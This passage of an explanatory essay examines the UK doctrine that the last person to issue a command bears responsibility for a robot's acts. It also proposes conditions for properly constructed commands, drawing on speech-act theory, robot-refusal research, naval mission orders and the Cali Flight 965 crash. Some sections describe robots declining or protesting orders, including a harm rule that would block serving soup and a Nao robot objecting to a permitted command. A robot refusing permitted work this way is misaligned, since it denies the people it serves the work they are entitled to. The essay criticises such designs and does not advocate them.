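# Defective commands to robots and the responsibility of the last person to give an order

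## The two rules and where they come from

Many robots act on instructions from people. A pilot on the ground may send an unmanned aircraft to watch a road, or a householder may ask a machine to clear the table. Such an instruction is a command when the person giving it claims the authority to do so, and that person is the commander, whether soldier or householder.

Discussions of these machines often centre on two rules. One is that a robot should act only on a properly constructed command, one that is intelligible, specific enough to act on, feasible, authorised and permissible. A command that fails any of these conditions is defective, and a robot that receives one should hold off and refer the choice to a person with authority over it. Under the other rule, the last-commander principle, the last person to issue the command authorising an activity is responsible for it.

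Suppose a shift supervisor tells a warehouse robot to move "those pallets" out of the way. There are two stacks in front of the robot, and it can't tell which one she means or where to put it. Her command is defective, so the robot stops and asks. She tells it to take the left-hand stack to bay four. The robot does so, and the stack blocks a fire door. By the last-commander principle, the supervisor is responsible for the blocked door. She would also have been responsible if the robot had guessed, but holding her responsible seems much fairer when she chose both the pallets and the place herself.

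The last-commander principle supports the rule on commands, but not the reverse. A person can accept the rule and reject the principle, because a robot could query every defective command in a warehouse where the supervisor, employer and manufacturer shared responsibility for the results. The two also have quite different origins.

### Paragraph 510

The last-commander principle has a documented source in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, 30 March 2011). Paragraph 510, headed "Accountability", states that legal responsibility for any military activity "remains with the last person to issue the command ...".

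With the word "remains", the ministry presented the principle as a continuation of its practice with crewed aircraft. It cited no statute, treaty or judgment for the principle. Earlier in the same chapter, it had described most of the legal issues as "simply a variation of those associated with manned systems". Somebody commands an aircraft whether or not anyone sits in it, so the law of armed conflict (the rules on how wars may be fought) governs its use either way.

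Three assumptions hold the principle up. The ministry states two of them openly and calls the other implicit.

Before a system is released to service, someone must have shown that its basic principles of operation are lawful. States that have signed the Geneva treaties must review new weapons for this purpose, and in Britain the job fell to lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which also published the note. A commander is therefore responsible for how she uses a machine that others have already vetted.

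The person giving orders must also keep the system's use lawful throughout the task. This is a heavy burden because it covers everything that happens after the order, and meeting it depends on what the commander can see. The UK Ministry of Defence observed that a remote pilot relies entirely on the aircraft's sensors for awareness of its surroundings, and that an operator who monitors a highly automated aircraft instead of steering it will know less about what it is doing from moment to moment.

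Finally, the system must still behave predictably after it receives its orders. This is the implicit assumption, and the one the principle depends on most, because an order can authorise what a machine later does only if the person giving the order could predict it, at least roughly.

The ministry itself called this assumption "problematical as systems become more complex and operate for extended periods", and added that predictability is probably "inversely proportional to mission and environmental complexity". It gave no way of measuring either predictability or complexity, so the second remark is better read to mean that predictability falls as complexity rises than as a formula in which doubling the complexity halves the predictability.

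The admission that predictability could be in doubt is hard to reconcile with definitions that the UK Ministry of Defence gave three chapters earlier. It defined an automated system as one that follows a pre-defined set of rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher level intent and direction" and chooses among courses of action. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be. The ministry held that no unmanned aircraft then in service or development was autonomous in this sense. Every aircraft to which paragraph 510 applied in 2011 was therefore predictable by definition.

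Prediction seems to mean different things for an engineer and a commander. An engineer with the full set of rules and a full record of sensor inputs could work out what an automated aircraft would do. A commander issuing an order does not yet know what inputs the aircraft will receive. The last-commander principle depends on the commander being able to predict what the aircraft will do, and a definition based on rules cannot ensure this.

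What the last human command covers depends on the setting, as two of the ministry's examples show. British forces in Afghanistan used automated guns against incoming rockets and mortar rounds, because no human could respond in time. The last human command is the decision to put the gun in automatic mode. Whoever gives it does not choose the individual shots, but knows fairly well what the gun will shoot at, because its task is narrow. The other example is an aircraft that searches an area for a given type of target. If it reports each contact to a supervisor, who then authorises an attack, the last command is recent and concerns that particular target. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data. It considered this "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system properly assessed military necessity, humanity,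 distinction (telling military targets from civilians) and proportionality (keeping incidental harm in bounds), and satisfied the rules of engagement.

The campaign group Article 36 (2020) quoted this passage in its assessment of the note. The step is technically small, but it moves the role of last commander, and the responsibility that goes with it, from the supervisor who approved the attack to whoever ordered the mission. That person may have known the area and the type of target but nothing about the particular target the aircraft struck. However, the ministry expected the step to be very hard in practice, because distinction and proportionality call for judgement, and it said it had no intention of building systems without human intervention in the weapon command chain.

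From the weakness of the predictability assumption the UK Ministry of Defence drew three practical requirements:

- On long missions in complex settings, whoever holds legal responsibility must exercise some supervision throughout.
- Any system that carries weapons will therefore need a two-way data link to its controlling authority, although the link need not be continuous.
- A complex weapon system will probably need a log of authorisations and decisions, as an audit trail for any later legal enquiry.

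These requirements are sensible, but they change the principle they are meant to protect. A supervisor who watches an aircraft go wrong and does nothing has issued no command. If she is still responsible, it is because she could have intervened, and paragraph 510 then rests on control as well as on the last command. Whenever the data link is down, the commander has to rely on prediction again. The log can help an enquiry identify the last commander by showing who gave which order, but it does not make the machine's conduct foreseeable when she gives the order.

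The ministry noted that two earlier articles had suggested it can be unclear whether the pilot, the design authority or the regulator is liable for a wrongful weapon release. It replied that certification frees the designers from liability, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Gillespie and West, and the missing source of the other rule

For a fuller discussion of the law, the ministry referred readers to a 2010 paper by Tony Gillespie and Robin West, *Requirements for Autonomous Unmanned Air Systems set by Legal Issues*, in The International C2 Journal ("C2" is short for command and control). Both worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research establishment. *Drone Laws* (2011), an article by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, describes their argument. Gillespie and West set out the same four legal principles of necessity,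 humanity, distinction and proportionality, and asked which of the "authorized entities" in an aircraft's chain of command could be non-human while the system still met the legal requirements. They thought that people make good qualitative decisions and machines make good quantitative ones, so engineers would have to turn the qualitative legal criteria into quantitative ones before a machine could take over a post in the chain. They also allowed that a fully autonomous weapon might never be acceptable.

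The ministry cites this paper at paragraph 502, beside a general remark about the law, and not at the sentence in paragraph 510 on the last person to issue a command. Paragraph 510 does echo the paper in using the phrase "authorised entity" for whoever holds legal responsibility. Drone Wars UK also noticed that Gillespie and West had disclaimed any plan for systems without human intervention in almost the same words as the ministry. These similarities suggest that the ministry's drafters had the paper in mind, but they do not show that Gillespie and West invented the last-commander principle.

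Under the principle, a machine that takes over a post in a chain of command does not become the last commander, because paragraph 510 refers to a person. The responsibility attached to that post moves up to the nearest human above it. Each post that a machine fills adds to the distance between the last human command and the act.

The rule on properly constructed commands, however, does not appear in paragraph 510, which presupposes a command and concerns only who gave it. Drone Wars UK does not report any such rule in Gillespie and West either, and it would be a mistake to credit them with it.

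The closest parallel is in Gillespie's later work. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) divides a system into nodes, each a human, a machine or a mixture of the two. Every node has an "authorised power", which is the set of actions it may take without referring to its superior. It may take no other actions. When the system is uncertain about an action's outcome, or when the action would exceed a preset limit, it must first present the action and the reasons for it to the human team leader.

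This rule about referral resembles the duty to seek guidance, but it applies to the action, while the rule on commands applies to the instruction. The two can therefore give different answers. Moving either stack of pallets may be within the warehouse robot's authorised power, even though the supervisor's words do not settle which stack to move. A clear command may also call for an action beyond that power. Gillespie allocates responsibility more widely than the ministry did. He requires that an enquiry be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation using the system or the one supplying it. That person could be the last commander or someone at the manufacturer.

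*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box*, a page by the arms company BAE Systems, similarly treats human drone operators as a model for machines because they know which situations require them to "pause and seek guidance". A company page is weak evidence of how any machine behaves, and this one concerns the limits of an operator's authority, not whether an order is well made. The rule on properly constructed commands is best treated as a proposal that has similarities to engineering and military practice. It must be judged on the arguments for it, not on the authority of the 2011 doctrine.

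### What became of the note

That authority was modest in any case. In the note's preface, the UK Ministry of Defence warned that it "does not describe a position of consensus" and said it aimed to energise debate. In 2017 the ministry replaced the note with a fuller publication, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2), written to guide operational commanders and planning staff. A later amendment stated explicitly that Britain operates its unmanned aircraft in compliance with national and international law. The government's copy is now marked "archive", and Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the House of Lords in April 2023, describes the publication as "now withdrawn". Paragraph 510 is therefore evidence of how the ministry reasoned in 2011, not of present British policy.

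The 2017 replacement kept one part of the 2011 reasoning, the idea that a fully autonomous weapon understands higher-level intent. Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, endorsed the criticisms that this wording set a technical standard so high that perhaps no machine could meet it, and that it departed from the definitions many other states used. The United States, for instance, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The choice of definition affects the last-commander principle because a higher standard for autonomy means that more machines count as merely automated, which makes it easier to assume that their commanders can predict them.

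### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" can mean at least four things, and the last-commander principle is more plausible for some of them than for others. The warehouse case is enough to distinguish them.

Causal responsibility means having helped to cause an outcome. Suppose the supervisor sends the robot to bay four, where the floor gives way because of a leak that nobody could have detected, and the falling stack injures a man. Her command was one of the causes of his injury, but nobody would blame her for it.

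A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. If someone tells a robot to throw out the flowers that staff left on a dead colleague's workbench, she has probably broken no law and owes nobody damages, but her colleagues would still be right to blame her.

A person or company is legally liable for a harm when the law requires them to pay for it or exposes them to punishment for it. Liability does not always require fault. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for damage that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee well.

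The last is the duty to answer for an outcome, which means explaining it to the people it affected or to an enquiry. The site manager may have been on holiday when the stack fell. She did not cause the accident, deserves no blame and will not personally pay, but the injured man's family can reasonably expect her to find out what happened and tell them.

These distinctions matter most when a machine does something its commander could not foresee. *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, McDermid and Porter's commentary on an accident involving an Uber vehicle, describes a "responsibility gap" as a situation in which nobody controls a system's actions well enough to assume responsibility for them. A legislature can close such a gap in one sense by naming somebody who must pay, but it cannot make that person blameworthy this way. If the last commander neither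 foresaw the harm nor could have prevented it, the law may still make her pay, though the people who seem to be owed an answer will have nobody they can fairly blame.

The UK Ministry of Defence claimed only that the last commander is legally responsible. This responsibility includes a duty to keep the system's use lawful during the task, as well as liability afterwards. The heading "Accountability" and the proposed log suggest that the commander also has a duty to answer to others, though the ministry mentioned only a legal enquiry. It did not claim that the last commander is the main cause of what happens. It discussed moral questions separately, beginning at paragraph 516, where it distinguished whether an action is legal from whether it is morally justified. The "moral responsibility on every commander" it described there is a duty to reduce loss of life on both sides, owed before anyone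 acts. It did not address whether the commander deserves blame when a machine goes wrong.

Paragraph 510 also concerns military activity, where a commander has a place in a chain of authority, rules of engagement to follow and a machine that government lawyers have reviewed. A householder giving orders to a domestic robot has no chain of authority or rules of engagement, and may know nothing about the machine beyond the information supplied with it. Anyone who wants to hold her responsible as the last commander, and to blame her as well as make her pay, needs premises that the paragraph does not contain.

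## What makes a command properly constructed

A robot that acts only on properly constructed commands needs a way to recognise them. Long before anyone gave spoken orders to a robot, philosophers of language asked what must be true for one person's words to count as an order to another. Most of the five conditions come from their answers.

### Ordering as an act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act, to a first approximation, as an act that a person can perform by saying that she is performing it. Someone can resign by saying "I resign", but cannot convince anyone just by saying "I convince you". Ordering is a speech act because someone can give an order by saying "I order you to leave".

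Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, observed that utterances like these are neither true nor false but can still go wrong. He listed six conditions for success, which later writers call felicity conditions. The first four are that an accepted procedure exists, that the people and circumstances are right for it, and that everyone involved carries it out correctly and completely. If any of these fails, the act misfires. A passer-by who smashes the bottle against a new ship and announces a name has not named the ship, because nobody appointed him to do it. The last two are that the participants have the thoughts and intentions the procedure calls for, and that they act accordingly afterwards. Someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has abused the procedure, but she has still promised.

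Austin gives the example of a castaway on a desert island who tells another to go and pick up wood. The other replies that he doesn't take orders from him, though a captain on board ship would have had the authority to give that order. Austin saw two ways to describe what went wrong. Either the speaker was the wrong person to use the procedure, or the procedure was incomplete because the hearer had not first made the speaker an authority by promising to obey him. Austin thought the choice between these descriptions did not matter in principle. For robots, the second is a useful reminder that someone has to establish authority before orders are given. A robot cannot confer authority on anyone by promising to obey, so its owner or operator has to settle in advance whose orders it takes.

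A void act can still have consequences. As Austin noted, a bigamist's second marriage is void, but he still commits bigamy. The castaway who hears a void order can ignore it, but a robot that doesn't check the speaker's authority will fetch the wood, and the order will have the same physical effect as a valid one.

John Searle developed Austin's ideas in *Speech Acts* (1969), where he gave rules for individual acts. A teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University sorts these rules into four kinds. For a request they run roughly as follows:

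- **Propositional:** the speaker describes some future act of the hearer.
- **Preparatory:** the hearer is able to do it, and it isn't obvious that the hearer would do it anyway.
- **Sincerity:** the speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- **Essential:** the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

An order has the same rules and one more preparatory condition, that the speaker has authority over the hearer. Thomas, whose textbook the teaching page summarises, thinks Searle's framework probably fails to specify the conditions for each act. This is a serious problem for a theory of language, but less serious for an engineer, who needs a list of things to check rather than a complete definition of ordering.

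### Five tests for a robot

At Tufts University, two roboticists turned felicity conditions into questions for a robot to settle before it agrees to do anything. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, began with a model of how people come to understand each other. The hearer attends to the speaker, perceives that he is addressing her, works out the literal meaning of his words and infers what he wants. Even then she has not agreed to anything. She may understand perfectly well that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request, and turn it down. Briggs and Scheutz proposed five tests that a request should pass before a robot accepts it:

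1. **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity:** is the robot physically able to do it, both now and normally?
3. **Goal priority and timing:** is the robot able to do it right now?
4. **Social role and obligation:** does the robot's role oblige it to do it?
5. **Normative permissibility:** would doing it violate any normative principle?

They built a partial version of these tests into DIARC/ADE, the software architecture of their robots. The central rule is

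obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

where α is the robot and φ is the result that somebody wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to bring φ about and has no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor's wishes create an obligation unless they concern goals reserved for an administrator, whose wishes cover those as well. Permission to leave φ undone comes from a single safety principle: if φ could possibly harm any agent, including the robot, then any agent may decline.

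The fifth test concerns whether an act would violate a norm, but this rule blocks any act that the robot may decline, and possible harm is enough to let it decline. Hot soup can scald people, so a robot with a rule about scalding would never serve soup. A working system would need to weigh the size and likelihood of a harm against the value of the task.

The best-known demonstration used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a table. An operator told it to sit down and then to stand up, and it did both. When told to walk forward, the robot first switched on its sonar sensors, which detected no surface ahead, so the attempt failed. "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead," it replied. The operator repeated the command. The robot now had a record of the missing support, so the safety principle applied before it made an attempt, and it objected that walking forward was unsafe.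 The operator said, "I will catch you." The robot accepted this and walked forward on the next command.

The operator used the same two words each time. The robot reported a failed attempt in its first refusal and a danger in its second. The final command succeeded because the promise created an exception to the safety rule. Whether a command is properly constructed therefore depends on the situation and on what the commander has said before, as well as on its wording. The exception is also a weak point, because the published rules don't require the robot to check whether the operator can catch it or means to, so an insincere promise would have repaired the command just as well.

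Ackerman, an editor at the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes two companion dialogues in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*. In one, a person tells a robot to walk into a wall that the person knows is not solid. In the other, the robot refuses because the person does not have the right relationship to it. Ackerman explains the fourth test as whether the robot believes that the speaker has the authority to give the order. Under this explanation, the test is close to Searle's extra condition on orders.

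These were all proof-of-concept demonstrations. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the function that finds an explanation when the robot declines a goal by hand, and they were still planning a systematic evaluation. The dialogues show that a program can distinguish several reasons for refusal, but not that it can do so reliably with ordinary people in everyday settings.

A robot can also protest when nothing is wrong with a command. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people told a Nao to knock over towers of coloured cans. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, which they had seen it finish building, but it gave way after three repeated requests. It could knock the tower down, and the person in charge of the task had ordered it to. The protest tested how people respond to an objecting robot, and such a protest is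 not evidence that the command is defective.

### Five conditions and their defects

All five of the Tufts tests presuppose that the robot has already worked out what the speaker wants. But the robot may not recognize that it is being given a command, or it may find that the command fits several different actions. Austin noticed the first problem. He said that a promise normally needs somebody to hear it and understand it as a promise, but he left misunderstanding out of his six conditions. For robots, both problems are common enough that each should have its own condition.

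Knowledge, capacity and timing, however, can form a single condition. Whether the robot never learned to fold sheets, has a broken arm or is in the middle of another job, the result for the commander is the same because the sheets stay unfolded for now. This leaves five conditions, each with a matching defect.

| Condition | What it requires | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | The robot can tell that someone is giving it a command and what the words mean | Unintelligible |
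| Specific enough | The words and the setting settle every choice that matters to the commander or to anyone affected | Underspecified |
| Feasible | The robot has the skill, the physical means and the time | Infeasible |
| Authorised | The commander has the authority to give this command to this robot | Unauthorised |
| Permissible | Carrying out the command would break no law, rule or moral norm that applies | Impermissible |

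Every command leaves some choices open, but it is underspecified only when one of those choices matters. A supervisor who sends a robot to bay four, for example, doesn't say which wheel should turn first and has no reason to care.

Authority is usually limited to certain people, tasks and times. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a stranger in the street who asks a robot to follow him but has no relationship to it that would oblige it to go. In another of their examples, a care home resident asks a robot to help in her room when it is supposed to stay available in the common area. She may well have the right to ask for its help at other times, but this request falls outside its present duties. Goal priority is therefore partly a matter of authority, because a busy robot could often physically drop what it is doing, and the question is whether this person may tell it to.

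The third example from Briggs and colleagues shows that a properly constructed command can still have a bad result. A contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and it tears a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor had every right to ask for a plank, and any human assistant would have understood him. The robot wrongly treated whatever it could reach as available. Briggs and colleagues suggest that if he had asked for a plank from the fence, the robot could have taken the request to imply consent to take one. The contractor would then have been more at fault.

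Unauthorised and impermissible commands are easy to confuse because in both, a person orders something she should not. A command is unauthorised if somebody else could properly have given it, and impermissible if nobody could. An unauthorised command is still a command, since giving a command only requires claiming authority, although Austin might have called it void.

The type of defect also affects how the robot should respond. A robot can naturally respond to an underspecified command with a question, but if it is ordered to hit a resident, it should not ask which one. Briggs and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that even asking for clarification about an inappropriate action can have a bad influence on the person who gave the command and bystanders. They recommend clear refusal instead. The robot can still seek guidance, as long as it rejects the act first.

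### One command in a care home

Suppose a nurse in a care home tells a robot to "clear the table by the window". Two tables stand by the window. One has dirty lunch plates, and the other has tablets that a resident is due to take at two o'clock.

The command to clear the table is underspecified. The robot hears every word and knows how to clear a table, but the command could mean either of the two tables. "Clear" also leaves open where to put things, since plates go to the kitchen and medicine tablets do not. If the robot guesses, it could easily take away the medicine, which is a reason to ask.

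The command would have a different defect, unintelligibility, if the television were so loud that the robot caught only the words "clear" and "window". The nurse might want somebody to clean the window, or she might be talking to a colleague about the weather, so the robot would have no list of tables to choose from.

Suppose she repeats herself and points to the table with the plates. The command is intelligible and specific enough, but a row of wheelchairs blocks the way, so it is infeasible. It would also be infeasible if the robot had never learned to handle crockery, or if it were supporting a resident trying to walk. The nurse would want to know the reason, because she can move the wheelchairs or wait until the resident sits down, but if the robot cannot handle crockery she will have to clear the table herself.

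A visitor to a care home wants somewhere to play cards, so he points to a table with medicine on it and tells a robot to clear it. Visitors may order a robot to take plates to the kitchen, but only nursing staff may order it to move medicine, so his command is unauthorised. There would have been nothing wrong with the same command if he had pointed to the other table, which had only plates on it. The robot therefore cannot decide whether he has the authority until it knows which table he means.

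The nurse has authority over the tablets, but suppose she is angry with the resident and tells the robot to throw them away before two o'clock. Nobody at the home could properly give that command, so it is impermissible, and a more senior nurse could not make it permissible by repeating it. If the visitor gave the same order, it would also be unauthorised. Austin accepted that a speaker can go wrong in two ways at once and that the categories sometimes overlap.

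The afternoon could also go wrong if the staff had numbered the tables and the nurse mixed up the numbers. She wants the plates gone but says "Clear table two", which is where the tablets are. The robot's routine for medicine is to return it to the locked trolley, and nurses often ask for this. Her command is intelligible, specific, feasible, authorised and permissible, but it isn't what she meant.

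A mistake like this is not a sixth defect, and Austin also treated mistakes separately from his conditions. He said that any action can go wrong through accident, duress or mistake, and that these normally belong under headings like "extenuating circumstances", which affect how much we blame the person who acted. He also objected to the idea that a promise is an inward act that the words merely report, because it would give every promise-breaker an excuse. He was discussing insincerity, not slips of the tongue, but a similar point applies to the nurse. She did order the robot to clear table two, and what she had in mind may excuse her without changing what she ordered.

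An attentive colleague might wonder why she wanted the tablets put away and the dirty plates left out. A robot could perhaps learn to ask about such oddities, but the rule does not require it to, because the command is properly constructed. The Air Inter crash of 1992 probably involved a similar mistake, in which the autopilot accepted a valid entry that did not mean what the crew intended.

### Orders that people can check in advance

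People rarely give each other perfectly specified instructions, as Briggs and colleagues point out, and they sort out most defects by talking as misunderstandings arise. This works less well for an underwater vehicle that may spend much of its mission with nobody to ask, so its commander has to find as many defects in its orders as possible before it leaves.

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School developed mission orders for this purpose. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes control software modelled on a submarine's crew. The lowest level does the work of the sailors who operate the rudders and diving planes. The middle level does the work of the officers on watch, such as navigating and avoiding obstacles. The top level does the commanding officer's job of choosing which goal to pursue next.

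The top level works as a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Each goal in the mission is a state. The orders specify which goal follows if the vehicle succeeds, fails or cannot continue without violating an ethical constraint. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) sets out a rescue mission in this form. The vehicle launches and goes directly to the sailor's best known location, or searches if the position is unknown. The commander devotes one of the eight phases to unexpected problems, ordering the vehicle to "halt and await further orders".

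With a fixed set of goals, people can trace every route through the mission before launch. If a mission has five goals with three possible endings each, and the vehicle attempts no goal more than once, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of outcomes to examine. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues want people to test the orders in a form they can read and run through themselves, before robot specialists translate them for the vehicle. A senior mission specialist then approves the orders and can "reasonably assume legal accountability" for any errors in them. This approval is a stronger basis for responsibility than merely giving the last order, because the specialist has had a chance to see where each branch leads.

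In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe a three-step method for preparing orders. Planners first write the orders in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms may combine, so that people and machines can read them. They then test the orders for logical coherence and run them in simulation. They repeat the process until the orders are ready to use.

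These checks should remove nearly all unintelligible commands, because software can reject anything outside the vocabulary. They also remove much of the underspecification. A person can say "search over there" and wave an arm, but a formal search order can require an area with definite boundaries, and the planner has to say what the vehicle should do if the search fails. The software can confirm only that the planner has filled in these details, not that she picked the right area.

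The Monterey researchers also wrote rules that exclude some infeasible missions. The rules bar a vehicle from a mission if it lacks a capability that one of the goals requires, or if it cannot detect when it is about to violate a constraint. They compare the orders with a description of the vehicle. If the vehicle's sonar breaks on the second day, a mission that needs it becomes infeasible even though it passed the check.

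Brutzman, Blais and Wu recommend digital signatures and encryption to establish authority, so that the vehicle can confirm where an order came from even when an opponent is interfering with its communications. A valid signature is good evidence of who sent an order, but it does not establish that the sender was entitled to order that action unless somebody has also given the vehicle a list of what each sender may order.

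Permissibility is the hardest condition to check in advance. Planners can write constraints into a mission and confirm that the vehicle can monitor them, but no test will include a constraint that nobody thought of. An adversary can also deceive the vehicle once it is at sea. In one of the 2020 scenarios, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit the electronic signals of a warship. If the robots react immediately, they attack a friendly or neutral ship, and the result is a war crime. An order to strike back at an enemy warship could still pass every test before launch, because the error lies in identifying the ship. Brutzman, Blais and Wu propose that a human must confirm the identification and authorise any lethal force during the mission. Similarly, in the 2013 design, if an enemy submarine escapes into a prohibited marine reserve, the vehicle either abandons the mission or refers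 the decision to its command.

Rehearsal lets the commander watch what an order would make the vehicle do, which gives her a chance to catch one she did not mean. The nurse has no time to rehearse clearing a table, but the home could give her a screen that makes her choose between table one and table two. This would prevent her original underspecified command. But if she taps "two" when she means "one", the robot will still take away the tablets and leave the plates.

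## Why a robot should ask rather than guess

Careful preparation removes many defective commands, but some will still reach a robot in the middle of its work. The argument that it should then ask, and not act on its best guess, has four premises:

1. A defective command leaves several acts open.
2. A robot that proceeds selects one of them.
3. The commander did not authorise that selection.
4. An act with serious effects needs authorisation from someone with authority over it.

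If any of the acts that an order leaves open would have serious effects, the robot should therefore ask the person who gave the order to choose before it acts. If the care-home robot guesses which table the nurse meant and takes away the tablets, it has made a decision about a resident's medicine that the nurse did not make.

### Testing the premises

An underspecified command leaves the robot several possible acts to choose from, and an unintelligible one leaves too many for it to list. An infeasible command also usually leaves several substitutes. For example, a robot that cannot get past the wheelchairs could take the plates out through the garden or put them on a nearer shelf.

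The full argument applies only to commands that are unclear or that the robot cannot carry out as given, not to unauthorised or impermissible ones. The visitor who pointed to the table with the medicine made it clear what he wanted, but his lack of authorisation is enough reason not to obey him. If nobody could authorise an act, asking the commander to choose would achieve nothing.

People can easily miss what a command leaves open. In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), which Briggs and colleagues discuss, two engineers are trying to repair a mining base on Mercury. One of them, Donovan, sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some selenium. He tells it where to go and adds, "Go get it – that's all." The order seems to need no clarification. Speedy must obey orders and protect itself. Orders normally come first, but Speedy is an expensive model, so its makers gave self-protection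 extra weight. The selenium lies among caustic vapours, and Donovan gave his order without urgency, so Speedy circles the deposit until one of the men puts himself in danger, which triggers the rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm.

The order specified what Speedy should fetch and from where, but not how much damage it should accept to get the selenium. Briggs and colleagues blame the dilemma on poor communication, not on the robot's moral rules. In their rewritten version, Speedy reports the vapours by radio and warns that it will probably suffer damage if it carries on. Donovan replies that the men may die without the selenium, and Speedy proceeds. In another version, Speedy checks the geological charts before it leaves and objects to the location, so Donovan names other places to look. The second exchange is better because it takes place before anyone has lost several hours.

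A robot that proceeds on an unclear command selects an act, even if it does not compare alternatives. If it always goes to the nearest table, the programmer made most of that selection months earlier. This matters for responsibility because a default can seem neutral when it is somebody's earlier decision about how to carry out an order.

The premise most open to dispute is that the commander did not authorise the selection. People who give orders usually leave some choices to whoever carries them out. A nurse who asks for a chair from a stack of identical chairs has authorised the robot to bring any of them. She could also delegate a choice that matters, by asking for the most comfortable chair. Neither command is defective. The difficulty arises when the commander says nothing about a choice. If the nurse doesn't mention the tablets, the robot cannot tell from her words whether she trusted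 it to leave them alone or didn't notice them, and asking is usually an easy way to find out.

A serious act needs authorisation because somebody usually has a right to decide about it, as the resident does about her own medicine, and because people will want someone to answer for the result. This premise holds if it allows for general authorisation given earlier. When a resident slips, the robot should catch her without asking first, and the home presumably put it there expecting it to do such things.

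Even if all four premises are granted, they do not quite show that the robot should ask. They show only that it should not go ahead without authorisation, and it could meet that requirement by doing nothing. Asking is better than doing nothing because the commander wanted something done and can often supply the missing detail in seconds. This reason holds only if she can be reached, understands the question and has time to answer it.

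### Flight 965 and the letter R

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain at night, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, traces the crash in large part to a single letter that one of the pilots typed into the flight computer.

Cali's airport lies in a long valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet, and the controllers there had no radar. The flight was running about two hours late. When the controller offered a runway they could approach straight in, the captain and first officer accepted in about four seconds. They then had to find a new chart, reprogram the computer and descend quickly, all at the same time.

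The new approach used a radio beacon called Rozo, close to the runway, which the chart marked with the letter R. One of the pilots typed R. The computer listed twelve beacons that used the letter, with the nearest at the top. The top entry was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 130 miles to the east-northeast. Rozo was not on the list. The pilot selected and executed the top entry, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains, still descending.

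The Colombian government had given both beacons the letter R. Jeppesen Sanderson, the company that supplied the charts and the computer's database, could not store two Colombian beacons under one identifier. It gave the letter to Romeo, because Bogotá is the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name. The crew did not know that a pilot could select Rozo only by typing all four letters. Tuning in to the beacons would not have helped much either, because they transmitted on the same frequency and with the same Morse code, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1996).

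The left turn lasted 98 seconds. The crew turned right to get back in line with the runway, but by then a mountain stood between them and the airport.

The computer responded to an ambiguous entry by showing a list and leaving the choice to the pilot instead of guessing, which is roughly what the authorisation argument recommends. When investigators entered R in a simulator, a dashed white line also appeared on the map, running off the edge to the east-northeast, before anyone had confirmed the turn. The question was faulty because the list omitted the right answer and put a wrong one where a hurried pilot would expect to find it. The list gave each beacon's coordinates, but the NTSB thought these were slow and difficult to use under pressure. A pilot would have been much less likely to accept the top entry by mistake if the display had marked it as 130 miles off, on the far side of the mountains.

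Once the pilot had chosen Romeo, his command was intelligible and specific, although it wasn't what he meant. It was also unauthorised, because American required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change of course. But the computer let either pilot execute one alone from his own keyboard.

The air traffic controller had doubts that he could not express. The captain asked him two questions about the route that made little sense, one of them about flying to a beacon the aircraft had already passed. In his second interview, the controller told investigators that he would have pointed this out to a Spanish-speaking crew. His English outside routine aviation phrases was limited, so he repeated the clearance and asked how far the aircraft was from Cali. Aeronautica Civil concluded that he neither caused nor contributed to the accident.

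An earlier confirmation had also failed to expose a misunderstanding. The controller had cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing the Tulua beacon on the way. The captain repeated this back as "cleared direct to Cali" and said he would report Tulua, and the controller agreed. The captain then told the computer to fly direct to Cali, which removed Tulua and every other intermediate point from the display. The two men had agreed on the words but meant different routes. Repeating a command back can fail in the same way unless the robot describes what it is about to do in words its commander did not use.

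### How the jury divided the fault

Aeronautica Civil listed four probable causes, all of them failures by the crew. It treated the computer's naming convention and its deletion of intermediate points as contributing factors. It recommended, among other things, that Jeppesen tell airlines about every difference between its charts and its database, and that airlines tell their pilots.

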